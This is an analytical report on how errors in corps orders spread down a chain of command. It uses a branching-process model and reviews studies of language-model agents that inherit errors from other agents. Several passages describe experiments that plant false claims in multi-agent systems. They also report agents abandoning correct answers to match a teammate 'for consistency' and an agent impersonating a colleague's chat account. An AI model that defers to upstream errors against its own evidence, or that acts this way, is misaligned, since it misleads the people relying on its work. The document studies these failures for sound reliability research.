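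How much the error matters to 1st Brigade depends on its ammunition. The brigade expects to hold the reserve for two and a half hours, from 01:30 until 04:00, but will actually have to hold it until 05:00. Suppose it carries enough ammunition for four hours. The plan still works, but with a margin of only 30 minutes. With the correct time, the brigade would have started at 02:30 and had a margin of 90 minutes. It has inherited the error, and its spare ammunition has made up for it. If the second division then gets stuck in traffic for 45 minutes, 1st Brigade runs out of ammunition 15 minutes before the crossing starts, and a later investigation might well blame the traffic.

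3rd Brigade's order repeats the same wrong time, 04:00, but none of its tasks depend on it. The brigade was already going to clear the road before midnight so that its own supply trucks could use it. Its plan has therefore not inherited the error.

The second division is much better placed to notice the error. Its staff has to organize the march, and when it works out the drive it will find that the division cannot leave at 02:00 and cross at 04:00. It may tell the corps, or it may just leave an hour earlier. If it leaves earlier, the crossing starts at 04:00 and the first division's plan works as written, but the corps never learns that its agent uses the wrong speed, and the next order may contain the same mistake.

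An officer who draws the order's phase lines on a map will see the problem at once, because the first division would have to start five kilometers beyond the river and attack back toward its own side. The sentence about artillery is less obviously wrong on its own. A fire support officer at the division could copy into his annex that corps guns may fire beyond Ash without asking, but the ground beyond Ash includes the bridge and the far bank, which 2nd Brigade has to take.

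2nd Brigade will probably notice, since its own soldiers would be under fire from those guns. Until the corps confirms the correct line, the brigade must either hold its battalions behind Ash, which could make it late, or attack into an area where the corps may be firing, which could get its soldiers killed by their own artillery.

A passage point is a place where one unit moves through another. Suppose a plan includes an invented one, Passage Point 14. When a division planner tries to plot it, he finds that it has no location. He asks the corps, which has never heard of it. Sorting out the error takes the two staffs a few messages and perhaps an hour.

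The planner may fill the gap by assuming that the corps meant the road junction just past the bridge, then give the point those coordinates and send it to 2nd Brigade. The brigade receives an ordinary passage point with a name and a location, and has no reason to doubt either. If the second division's planner assumes a different junction, each division's plan will agree with the corps order, but their troops will wait for each other in two different places.

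**The wrong engineers.** The first division assigns the 21st Engineer Company to 2nd Brigade, which plans to have it strengthen the bridge for tanks. A staff should catch this error during mission analysis, when it compares its tasks with the units it has. The U.S. Army guide gives nearly the same example. A staff that has to cross a river but has no bridging equipment should discuss with the higher headquarters whether to change the mission or provide more resources.

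The division might report a shortage of bridging equipment without realizing that the corps had named the wrong company, but the corps would still have to look into the shortage. If the two companies had the same equipment, comparing their equipment would not reveal the error. The 12th Engineer Company should be moving toward the first division but has no order to do so. Its commander may be the first to notice the error, if he wonders why his bridging company has no part in a river crossing.

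### Why a false name surfaces more easily than a false time

A planner is more likely to notice an invented name than a wrong time. To use the name of a passage point, he has to find it on a map or in a list. If the name is invented, the search usually fails, and he can see that something is missing even if he knows nothing about rivers or tactics. To use a time, he adds to it or subtracts from it. He can subtract two hours from 05:00 as easily as from 04:00, so the calculation gives him no sign that he started from the wrong time.

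A wrong passage point number is usually easier to catch than a wrong crossing time. If the corps numbers its passage points from 1 to 99 and uses only 20 of those numbers, a number picked at random will match a real point about one time in five. The other four times, anyone who looks it up will find nothing. Almost any time during the night, however, is a possible crossing time. A clearly impossible time, such as one before the bridge is in friendly hands, will stand out, but an error of 30 to 60 minutes will usually leave the events in the right order.

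Language models tend to invent plausible names, though. If the real points are 11, 12 and 13, an invented Passage Point 14 fits the series, and a tired officer who can't find it on the map may assume that the map is out of date. Errors in unit designations fall between errors in names and errors in times in how easy they are to catch. Checking the list of units will expose an invented company but not a real company in the wrong place.

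This depends on someone looking for Passage Point 14 on a map. A staff or an agent working only from the text can copy the name from the corps order into the division order without checking it. The problem will then surface only when a brigade or battalion has to send soldiers there.

### A plan can nest perfectly inside a wrong order

Army staffs check their orders before the commander approves them. First, in what the U.S. Army calls reconciliation, they compare the main order with its own annexes to find gaps and disagreements. Then, in the crosswalk, they compare the order with those of higher and adjacent headquarters. Marine Corps University's *7-40 Crosswalk*, a teaching page, adds the orders of subordinate commanders to the comparison. Confirmation briefs follow once the order is issued. Much of this is meant to ensure that the plans nest.

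There is a strong argument that such checks cannot find an inherited error. A staff tests nesting by comparing two documents. If the first division faithfully builds its plan around the corps's incorrect crossing time of 04:00, its order will agree with the corps order, just as it would if both had the correct time. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the corps was right.

| | The subordinate plan follows the order | The subordinate plan departs from it |
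|---|---|---|
| **The order is right** | Passes the check, and is sound on this point | Fails the check, because of a misreading or a mistake |
| **The order is wrong** | Passes the check, with an inherited error | Fails the check, although it may be the better plan |

The bottom right-hand cell is the most awkward for anyone who relies on nesting. Suppose an officer in the first division knows those roads and quietly plans for 05:00. The crosswalk will show a one-hour discrepancy, and a busy staff may wrongly change the time back to 04:00. But the staff could also find the error through the discrepancy, if somebody asks which time is right before changing either. The outcome depends largely on whether the staff treats the higher order as the standard or as one of two sources.

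The other checks have the same limitation. Reconciliation will catch reversed phase lines if the main order reverses them and an annex does not, but it will miss the error if they are reversed throughout the order. In a confirmation brief, the first division's commander can restate the wrong crossing time perfectly. Comparing orders with a neighbor helps only if the neighbor has added its own knowledge. If the second division has copied 04:00 from the corps, the two divisions will agree on the wrong time.

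The reply to this argument is that planners do much more than compare documents. They know the purpose of the task, study the ground, and have their own units to move, so they can test an order against things that the higher headquarters did not write. Army guidance tells staffs to look for difficulties in the higher order and to raise them.

This outside test works fairly well in the river crossing. The phase lines conflict with the map, the passage point has no location, and the engineer company lacks the equipment for the job. 2nd Brigade also knows that it is taking the bridge so that another division can cross, which gives it reason to ask whether road builders are any use there.

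A stated purpose is a weaker safeguard when the purpose itself is wrong. Army staffs are supposed to understand the intent of the commander two levels up, so a brigade can compare the division's stated purpose with the corps's and may notice if the division has garbled it. If the corps staff garbled it first, the two statements will agree and the comparison won't reveal the error.

The first division cannot detect the wrong crossing time from its own timings either. Suppose its last battalion cannot be ready to attack before 00:30. The assault takes two hours, so the division cannot hold the bridge before 02:30 and would object to any earlier crossing time. The corps could therefore be wrong by up to two and a half hours without its crossing time conflicting with the division's own schedule.

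The argument about nesting holds for the formal comparison of orders, but the reply is right that good staff work includes much more. The outside test works only when the headquarters that receives the error has a fact that conflicts with it. The first division has such a fact for three of the four errors. The second division has one for the fourth, because it knows how fast its own trucks can drive.

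The corps could make that fact easier to find by showing how it calculated the arrival time. A bare "04:00" gives the first division's staff nothing to check. If the order also stated that the second division would leave at 02:00 and cover 60 kilometers at 30 kilometers an hour, any officer who had driven those roads at night would question the speed.

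## How one error multiplies down the chain of command

The number of plans a wrong corps order can spoil depends mainly on how many subordinates each headquarters has and on the survival rate, *s*, which is the chance that a subordinate headquarters carries over an error from the order above without correcting it. The calculations that follow are illustrative. They use round survival rates to show how the result changes, not rates observed in a real staff.

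### From one corps order to 39 plans

If every headquarters has three subordinates, a corps order feeds into 3 division plans, 9 brigade plans and 27 battalion plans, or 39 in all. Three is a reasonable approximation. The U.S. Department of War's public reference page *Military Units* lists two to five divisions in a corps, three or four brigades in a division, and three or more battalions in a brigade.

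If the corps order contains an error, each division takes it over with probability *s*, so on average it enters 3*s* division plans. It enters a brigade's plan only if the division missed it and the brigade then misses it too, which has probability *s*². For a battalion the probability is *s*³. The expected number of affected plans is therefore

3*s* + 9*s*² + 27*s*³

| Survival rate | Divisions (of 3) | Brigades (of 9) | Battalions (of 27) | All plans (of 39) |
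|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.70 | 7.29 | 19.68 | 29.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.10 | 4.41 | 9.26 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 7.1 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.2 |

Lowering the survival rate from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the total by about three quarters, because an error has to survive three times to reach a battalion. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a comparable rate of 0.92 to language-model agents that worked in layers, so 0.9 may be less pessimistic than it sounds.

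### The threshold at one third

If each headquarters has three subordinates and errors survive each staff's checks at a rate of *s*, the number of affected plans changes by a factor of 3*s* from each level to the next. The number grows if *s* is more than one third and shrinks if it is less. At exactly one third, each staff catches two out of three errors that reach it.

The more subordinate headquarters plan from one order, the larger the share of inherited errors they must catch to keep the number from growing at that step. The U.S. Army's manual on large formations, *FM 3-94* (2021), gives a division two to five brigade combat teams and two to four other brigades. As many as nine brigades may therefore plan from one division order, and they would have to catch eight out of every nine errors they inherit.

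As an error moves down the chain of command, the number of affected plans can grow while the share falls. At a survival rate of 0.5, an error enters an average of 1.5 division plans (half of them) and 3.4 battalion plans (an eighth of them). The corps has more orders to correct at each level down, though any one battalion's plan is unlikely to contain the error.

Mathematicians call this kind of spread a branching process. Each member of one generation produces a random number of offspring in the next. Here, the offspring of a wrong order are the subordinate plans that repeat its error. *T. E. Harris and Branching Processes* (Athreya and Ney, 2011) traces the subject to Francis Galton, who asked in the 1870s whether the family names of British peers would survive. It also gives the basic theorem that a line is certain to die out if the average number of offspring is one or less, unless every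 member always has exactly one. If the average is above one, the line may die out by luck or grow without limit.

The theorem applies to an unlimited number of generations, but a corps has only three levels of formal planning below it. With so few levels, the expected total does not jump when the survival rate passes one third. It rises from 2.4 plans at a rate of 0.30 to 3.7 at 0.37.

With so few levels, how far an error spreads depends heavily on chance. At a survival rate of 0.5, all three divisions catch the error about one time in eight, and it goes no further. All three miss it equally often, and it then enters about 14 plans on average. About one time in five, the error never reaches a battalion.

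Xie and colleagues derive a different threshold for agents that exchange messages over many rounds. An error grows if it spreads through the network faster than the agents correct it. Their formula measures growth through loops, in which a message can return to an agent that already sent it. Orders that only go down a chain of command form no loops. An error in them multiplies because each order has several readers, and it stops multiplying at the battalions.

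### What a battalion's plan carries

A battalion commander's plan may contain errors from four headquarters. Suppose each headquarters adds, on average, one error of its own in every ten plans, and the survival rate is 0.9.

| Where the error began | Average number in a battalion plan |
|---|---|
| Battalion | 0.100 |
| Brigade | 0.090 |
| Division | 0.081 |
| Corps | 0.073 |
| Total | 0.344 |

A battalion's plan contains about 0.34 errors on average, and 71% of them are inherited from higher headquarters. Even if the battalion made no mistakes itself, its plan would contain about 0.24 errors.

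If every headquarters halved the number of errors it adds, the battalion's total would fall to 0.17. If they kept adding errors at the old rate but the survival rate fell to 0.5, the total would fall to 0.19. In this example, better drafting and better checking of the order from above would reduce errors by about the same amount.

Weaker checking can also cancel out most of the benefit of adding fewer errors. Suppose the survival rate is 0.5 and staffs adopt an agent that halves the errors they add. Because orders look cleaner, officers at the next headquarters check them less carefully, and the survival rate rises to 0.9. The battalion plan then goes from 0.19 errors to only 0.17, while a corps that counted only the errors in its own drafts would report that it had halved them.

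### Errors that begin at corps, division or brigade

An error that begins lower down has fewer plans below it to enter.

| Where the error begins | Plans below | Affected at *s* = 0.9 | Affected at *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | 39 | 29.7 | 7.1 |
| One division | 12 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| One brigade | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

At a survival rate of 0.9, finding one error in the corps order protects eleven times as many plans as finding one in a brigade order, which is a good reason to put the most careful reviewers at corps. But reviewing only corps orders would leave most of the inherited errors in place, because the three divisions and nine brigades make mistakes too. If each headquarters adds 0.1 errors on average, the corps causes about 3.0 inherited errors across all the plans below it, the three divisions together also cause 3.0, and the nine brigades cause 2.4. At a survival rate of 0.5,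 the brigades cause the most, 1.35 against 0.7 for the corps.

In experiments with AI agents, errors also spread further when they started at the top. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in two systems in which a supervising agent directs several workers. The claim reached every agent in both systems when the supervisor had it first, but only 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other when a worker had it first. A worker's error spread only if the supervisor adopted it, much as a brigade's error reaches neighboring brigades only if the division adopts it.

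### Testing the assumptions

The sum assumes the same survival rate at every level, which is unlikely because a division has more specialists than a battalion, while a battalion is closer to the ground. Suppose one echelon checks orders well enough to lower its rate to 0.5 while the others stay at 0.9. The expected total is 16.5 plans if the careful echelon is the division, 17.7 if it is the brigade and 20.9 if it is the battalion. The expected number of affected battalions is 10.9 in each case, because the order in which the three rates are multiplied doesn't change the result. The effort differs much more, since careful checking takes three good staffs at division level and 27 at battalion level.

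Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, give a reason to distrust a single rate. They measured how each agent in a workflow responded to an error in its input, multiplied the responses along each path, and added up the paths, much like the sum above. Their predictions of how strongly the whole workflow would respond had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured results, compared with 0.04 to 0.27 when they used a single scaling factor for the whole workflow. The agents were answering general-knowledge questions, and the better method also tracked four types of error separately, so differences between agents don't explain the whole gap. Still, an army that measured one average survival rate for a whole corps could be badly wrong about where its errors go.

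Errors also differ in how easy they are to catch, and invented names are generally easier to catch than wrong times. Suppose half of all errors have a survival rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The expected number of affected plans is then about 15, compared with 7.1 if every error had the average rate of 0.5. Nearly all of the errors that reach battalions would be hard to catch, because three staffs in turn would have removed the easy ones.

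The average is the same whether or not the three divisions check independently. If they always caught or missed an error together, only the spread around the average would widen. But the average does rise if a brigade is more likely to miss an error because its division missed it, as may happen when both check with the same model.

This arithmetic assumes that catching an error stops it in only one branch. In practice, a division that finds a wrong time can tell the corps, which can correct the order for everyone. If every such discovery led to a correction before the brigades began planning, the expected total would fall from 29.7 to 24.0 at a survival rate of 0.9, and from 7.1 to 1.8 at 0.5. Reporting errors upward therefore reduces the total by a larger proportion where staffs are already fairly good at finding them.

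Errors may also skip levels. A brigade staff that reads the corps order directly can pick up an error that its division has already removed, although it can also notice that the two orders disagree. If all 39 headquarters took the wrong figure straight from a corps product, the expected number of affected plans would be 39*s*, or 19.5 at a survival rate of 0.5. That is nearly three times as many as when the error has to pass through each level. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, an error in the input shared by all agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error given to one agent.

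The assumption that an error matters to every subordinate probably inflates the result more than any other, because few errors do. The wrong engineer company in the river example mattered to only one division. If an error matters to only one of the three divisions but to everyone below it, the expected total at a survival rate of 0.9 drops from 29.7 to 9.9. If it matters to only one subordinate at every level, the total is 2.4. A headquarters can also pass on an error that does no damage to its own plan, as 3rd Brigade did with the wrong crossing time, so a more exact calculation would need one rate for copying an error and another for planning on it.

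### Plans affected and harm done

The number of affected plans shows how many orders someone has to correct, but it is a poor guide to the harm an error would do if left uncorrected. A misspelled road name could appear in all 39 plans without doing any harm, while a reversed artillery line could kill soldiers even if it reached only one battalion.

The harm from one error can also change as lower headquarters add detail. If a corps draws a boundary 300 meters from where it should be, the division may never notice a difference, but two companies that meet at the boundary could fire on each other. An overestimate of enemy strength may do less harm at lower levels. If the corps thinks it faces 40 tanks and there are 30, a division might hold back a reserve it doesn't need, while a battalion guarding one road junction would plan for perhaps one tank too many.

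Suppose the harm per affected plan changes by a factor *g* at each level down. Total harm then changes by a factor of 3*sg*. At a survival rate of 0.5, the number of affected plans grows by half at each level, but total harm falls by a quarter if the harm per plan halves. At a survival rate of 0.3, the number of affected plans shrinks by 10% at each level, but total harm grows by 80% if the harm per plan doubles.

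Even this treats the plans as separate, but they have to work together. If a division gives its three brigades an attack time that is an hour early and all three accept it, they still attack together. If one brigade corrects the time in its own plan without telling anyone, it attacks an hour after the other two. The chance that the three brigades end up with different attack times is 27% at a survival rate of 0.9 and 75% at a rate of 0.5. Better checking can therefore reduce the number of wrong plans but increase disagreement between neighboring brigades, unless staffs report the errors they find. The disagreement may expose the error if someone compares the brigades' plans in time.

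There appears to be no published survival rate for errors in real corps, division or brigade staffs, with or without agents. Researchers have tested how much battalion staffs retain from a briefing, but a staff that forgets part of a briefing also forgets some of the errors in it. There is no figure for the average number of errors a staff adds to its order, because the captains at Fort Polk reported the types of error but not how many there were. There are also no figures for the share of errors that matter to a given subordinate or the harm that each type does.

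The survival rate would be the easiest of these to measure. After an exercise, reviewers could identify errors in a division's order and look for each one in the brigades' orders. If the cases were independent, about 140 of them would be enough to estimate a rate near 0.9 to within five percentage points. With that margin, the expected total could still be anywhere from 26 to 34 of the 39 plans.

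## Whether an agent corrects or repeats an error it receives

Researchers have measured how often language-model agents repeat errors that other agents send them, but nobody has published such rates for real staffs. In the experiments, as in a chain of command, one agent finishes a piece of work and the next uses it to produce its own. Agents repeated between about 30% and 95% of the errors they received. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the receiving agent knew anything that contradicted the error.

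### Giving up a right answer for a wrong one

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff between two agents. A drafting agent, usually GPT-4o mini, answered a question and explained its answer. The receiving agent, which was one of five models, got that message and the evidence it needed to work out the answer itself. The 750 questions came from five test sets. Four tested reading, mostly with questions that require combining facts from several passages, and the fifth tested writing database queries.

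Each receiver also answered every question three times without the message. If it was right at least twice, the researchers counted the question as one it could solve alone. When the receivers had the message, they got 297 of 2,667 such questions wrong, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% to 32% depending on the model and test set.

Many of the messages were right, so that 11.1% does not measure how often errors survived. The drafting agent's error rate ranged from 13% on one test set to 61% on another. Of the 279 lost answers that the researchers could match to a right or wrong draft, 250 came from wrong messages. In 77 of the 82 lost answers they examined closely, the receiver had switched to the sender's wrong answer. Those 77 are inherited errors in the strict sense, because the receiver would have been right without the message.

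For a survival rate, only the wrong messages count. Gong and colleagues break these down for GPT-4o mini as the receiver:

| Test set | Wrong messages | Receiver repeated the error | Repeated it although it could solve the question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 100 | 61% | 23 of 60 |
| LBMusique (reading) | 70 | 71% | about 4 of 7 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 92 | 93% | about 8 of 14 |
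| DROP (reading) | 22 | 95% | 2 of 2 |

The counts in the last column come from rounded percentages and may be off by one. On HotpotQA, the only dataset with enough of these questions to support an estimate, the receiver repeated 38% of the errors it could have corrected. The third column also includes questions that were too hard for the receiver. A brigade staff is in a similar position when the division's order contains a figure that the staff cannot work out for itself.

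In one case, the question was which of two film directors came from the United States. The evidence showed that one was born in Connecticut and the other in Hong Kong, but the message named the one from Hong Kong. The receiver, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote that its teammate "oddly picks" that director, then gave the same answer "for consistency". An agent at the second division in the river crossing could similarly calculate from the division's own march speeds that the first vehicles will arrive at 05:00, and still write 04:00 in the plan because the corps order gives that time.

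### Familiar subjects and unfamiliar ones

Xie and colleagues tested chains of agents by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the error if it stated the false claim or drew a conclusion that depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. The survival rate in these chains was 0.92.

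Their model of the spread has two chances in it. In each round, an agent that has not yet adopted the error may adopt it from any agent that feeds it and already has it, and one success is enough. An agent that has adopted the error may also drop it. The researchers chose the values that best matched the spread they observed:

| Arrangement | Chance of adopting the error from one sender, per round | Chance of dropping it, per round |
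|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Chain with links between neighbors | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| One hub directing the others | 0.67 | 0 |
| Everyone connected to everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 |

Agents almost never dropped the error once they had it. In five of the six software frameworks tested, every agent ended up with it, including in systems with an agent assigned to review or quality assurance.

Even at the lowest adoption rate, 0.37, the claim spread to nearly all agents, because they received it from several sources. Suppose a brigade's agent reads the wrong crossing time in the division's order, in the corps order and in a shared database. If each reading has a 0.37 chance of convincing it, the chance that it is convinced at least once is 75%. The real figure is probably lower, since an agent with a good reason to reject the time once would have the same reason the next time.

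Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *Hallucination Cascade*. Their agents wrote on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire, and each later agent revised what the earlier ones had written. The researchers split every answer into single claims and used reference facts and a language-model judge to score each claim from 0 to 1 for how far it lacked factual support. The last agent's average score was 0.84 times the first agent's in chains of two agents and 0.64 times in chains of three, which means that errors weakened along the chain.

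They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| It disappeared | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It had been right, and the next agent spoiled it | 3.8% |
| It turned into a different claim | 1.6% |

These shares imply that roughly 52% of the claims that had been wrong survived as errors if those that became less wrong are counted, and roughly 31% if they are not. A sentence about Roman history can become less wrong, but it is hard to imagine how a passage point could.

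Revision also removed true statements. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even as unsupported claims became rarer. That loss is small in an essay but more serious in an order. If an agent deletes a real Passage Point 12 along with the invented Passage Point 14, its correction introduces a new error.

The result is harder to interpret because the models' order was fixed in the main experiment. GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B, when there was a third agent, last. Llama had the lowest error score of the three, but it always had two earlier drafts to work from, so its score may reflect either the model or its position. A separate comparison of six orders gave final scores from 0.26, with Llama last, to 0.34, with GPT-5.3 last. Jamshidi and colleagues note that when Llama went first, later rewriting could bring errors back.

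The two studies probably differ so much because of what the agents had learned in training. All three models had learned about photosynthesis, so each could check the draft against that knowledge. No model learns in training whether a project has moved its data, so an agent can't easily reject a plausible notice about it unless something else in the input contradicts the notice. If this explanation is right, an agent at a brigade should be fairly good at correcting errors about doctrine or the weight of a tank, but poor at correcting errors about when another division will reach the river tonight.

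### Reasoning step by step and showing the working

Gong and colleagues tested whether an agent catches more errors when it has to reason before answering. They gave it some messages containing mistakes the drafting agent had made itself, and others in which the researchers had reversed a correct conclusion.

Reasoning step by step helped a lot against planted errors. On HotpotQA, the share of right answers that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up fell from 45% to 9%, and the share for Kimi K2.6 fell from 15% to 1%. Three of the four models hardly changed when they faced the drafting agent's own mistakes. The fourth, GPT-5.4, worsened from 15% to 32%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

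A real mistake usually comes with the reasoning that led to it, which may make it persuasive. Experiments that plant errors without such reasoning could therefore make agents look better at correcting mistakes than they are. An army that wants to measure how often errors survive in its own planning would do better to use mistakes its agents have made in earlier drafts, such as the four kinds found at Fort Polk, than to invent new ones.

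Most other remedies did little. Receivers still followed wrong messages even when their instructions told them to put the evidence first. Receivers that answered the question before seeing a wrong message changed their answers once they saw it. General warnings brought small gains at best. Telling the receiver exactly where the mistake was did help, but only works if someone has already found the mistake.

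In another test, the researchers took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one other sentence, leaving reasoning that still supported the right answer. The receivers had already solved all of these questions without help.

| Receiver | LBMusique | HotpotQA | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 of 48 switched to the wrong answer | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
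| Kimi K2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

At most about a quarter of the errors remained, and almost none did when the evidence was a database structure, which leaves little room for interpretation. These questions were probably easier than the ones the drafting agent got wrong, since it had answered them correctly, so the two sets of rates are only loosely comparable.

This is a further, modest reason for orders to show how the staff arrived at a figure. If the corps order gives the right departure time, distance and speed, but a copying error makes the arrival time wrong, an agent at the division has a good chance of noticing. It would have less chance in the river crossing, where the wrong arrival time is consistent with the wrong speed.

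### Contradicting evidence that no agent used

An error that survives the first handoff can stay hidden for a long time. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. Half of the errors entered within the first 18% of the run, and the median gap between error and visible failure was 67% of the run. Most of the runs came from two sets with typical lengths of 33 and 9 steps, where 67% is about 22 and 6 steps.

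In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the system had received information that contradicted the error before it failed. No agent acted on that information in 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs. An agent or a tool detected some kind of problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response removed the error.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague where some files were. It renamed its own chat account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. The chat had twice displayed information that the agent could have used to identify the problem.

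Some errors began while the system was still setting up the task, as an error in a corps order would. In 10 of the 95 runs, the fault at that stage was in what the researchers call coordination state, which covers messages, delegation and handoffs. This category would include a manager agent giving its group the wrong task, but it also includes other faults, so the number of wrong tasks may be lower than 10.

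Going back to an earlier version often would not have helped. Restoring the agent to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. Similarly, reloading yesterday's draft does not help a brigade if the division's order was already wrong yesterday.

Late correction also leaves more to repair. The agents had produced an average of one round of work containing the error when Xie and colleagues stepped in at the second message of a run, and 3.9 rounds when they stepped in at the sixth.

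The figures from Wang and colleagues don't measure how often agents correct errors, because the sample includes only failed runs. It leaves out any run in which an agent noticed the contradiction, fixed the mistake and finished the task. Content filters also caused some of the failures. One of the two source collections includes 58 failed runs of a hand-built system. In 26 of those, a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software around it then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A staff that plans attacks with a commercial model might well set off such filters.

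### Orders from a superior

A brigade has to take a message from its division more seriously than one from a neighboring unit. Most of these experiments gave the sender no rank, so it is hard to tell whether agents do the same.

Gong and colleagues tested the effect of the sender's label by presenting the same message as a teammate's work, as a tool's unverified output, or with no source. On HotpotQA, the receivers abandoned correct answers about equally often in all three cases. None of the three cases gave the sender authority over the receiver.

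Xie and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of authority. They inserted a false claim into the work of six multi-agent systems, either stated plainly or worded as an official requirement, and checked whether it reached the final product. The plainly stated claim usually got through in fewer than 12% of runs, and never in more than 47%. Worded as a requirement, it got through in 85 to 100% of runs in five of the systems and in 32 to 52% in the sixth. But it got through almost as often when the researchers presented it as an urgent security matter, so the agents may have been responding to any stated reason to act rather than to authority in particular.

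The two results are compatible because labelling a message with its source is different from requiring the receiver to comply with it. An order identifies its source and requires compliance, so the higher rates are probably the better guide to how an agent would treat one. The experiment in which a supervising agent's error reached every worker doesn't show whether the supervisor's authority caused the spread, because a supervisor also communicates with more agents than a worker does.

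An easy test would change only the rank of the headquarters that sends the error. An agent planning for the second division would get the same march speeds and the same wrong crossing time in every trial. The time would come from the corps in half the trials and from the first division in the other half. The researchers could then repeat the test with an added instruction to report any conflict between an order and the division's own data.

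That instruction may matter more than the rank. An agent that drafts a brigade order will normally have instructions to carry out the division's tasks and nest its plan within the division's. If it does this well, it will repeat the wrong time. Army doctrine also calls for staffs to raise contradictions in the orders they receive, but the agent will do so reliably only if its instructions include that duty, and perhaps not even then. The receivers in the study by Gong and colleagues had instructions to trust the evidence and still followed the message.

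### Changing the order or asking about it

An agent would lose more accuracy than it gained if it distrusted everything it received in order to avoid inherited errors. In three of the test sets, removing a wrong message raised the receiver's accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, while removing a right one lowered it by 21 to 25 points.

The researchers therefore asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to pick out the wrong messages. On the database queries, where 61% of the messages were wrong, it found 61% of the wrong ones, and 92% of the messages it flagged were wrong. On the test set where only 13% of messages were wrong, it found 44% of the wrong ones, and 35% of its flags were correct. Removing the flagged messages from that set would have done more good than harm only if at least 94% of the flags had been correct.

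Orders are much more like the second case, because most of what they contain is right. If an order has 200 facts and figures, two of them wrong, an agent that flags 90% of wrong items and 5% of right ones will raise about 12 flags, 10 of them false alarms. If the agent replaces every flagged item with its own figure, it may introduce as many as ten errors to remove two. If it instead sends the division a list of 12 questions, an officer can probably answer them in half an hour.

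A wrong message may also contain useful information. When Kimi K2.6 wrote the drafts for LBMusique, drafts with wrong answers raised the receiver's score by 19 points on questions it could not solve alone, because their reasoning often included the facts the receiver needed. On questions the receiver could solve alone, they lowered its score by 23 points. An agent that discards a whole paragraph of an order because one time is wrong may also lose the road numbers in that paragraph.

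### Testing each agent separately

The rates measured so far come from particular models and tasks, so an army would need to measure its own. Yu and colleagues use tests of individual agents to predict how a whole workflow will respond to an error. They run each question twice, once with a planted error and once without, and a judge model scores how much each agent's input and output changed. About 100 pairs of runs per agent gave reasonably stable estimates.

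The method ranked workflows well but predicted the size of the effect less accurately. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for predictions from a single scaling factor. The scores measure how much an output changed, so they can't be used to calculate how often errors survived.

The method was more useful for finding the source of a problem. When the researchers disabled one agent, the method identified that agent in 77% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Picking the agent whose work had changed most succeeded in 43% of cases, with a false alarm rate of 23%. A corps could test its agents this way before an exercise, one headquarters at a time, to learn which one needs the closest supervision. The result would still depend on planted errors, which have the weakness already described.

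A reviewer can also learn from how a receiver used a message. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that an established method allows a risky sender only to increase the receiver's risk. Their model also lets the risk fall when the receiver visibly corrects a sender who is probably wrong. This improved the detection of wrong final answers by about 0.05 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is small and the models tested were tiny by current standards, but the result still suggests that a reviewer should read a brigade's plan alongside the division's order.

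### From test questions to a brigade order

The experiments give these rough survival rates for one handoff:

| Situation of the receiving agent | Experiment | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| It has little to check the error against | Xie and colleagues, chains | 0.92 |
| It has good evidence, and the sender made the mistake itself | Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| The same, but only for questions it can solve alone | Gong and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
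| It revises a text on a familiar subject | Jamshidi and colleagues | about 0.3 to 0.5 |

An agent that drafts a subordinate plan without human review could plausibly repeat an error at a rate of 0.6 to 0.95 when the error concerns facts specific to one operation, such as times, places and unit assignments. If the agent has data that contradict the error, 0.4 to 0.6 is a reasonable guess. These estimates are judgments from a handful of experiments, and the full range of the table is too wide to be much use in planning. In the branching calculation, a corps error reaches about two of the 39 plans below it at a rate of 0.3, and about 34 at a rate of 0.95.

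Several differences from the experiments suggest that the true rates for such an agent would be near the upper end. In most of the experiments the wrong item was the answer to the question, so the receiver had to think about it, whereas the wrong time in a division order is one detail among hundreds, and nobody asks the agent about it. Gong and colleagues also gave their receivers exactly the passages that contained the answer. A brigade has its own terrain data, reconnaissance reports and vehicle tables, but they are incomplete and sometimes wrong, and the agent first has to work out which of them are relevant to the crossing time. The agent is also instructed to obey the order.

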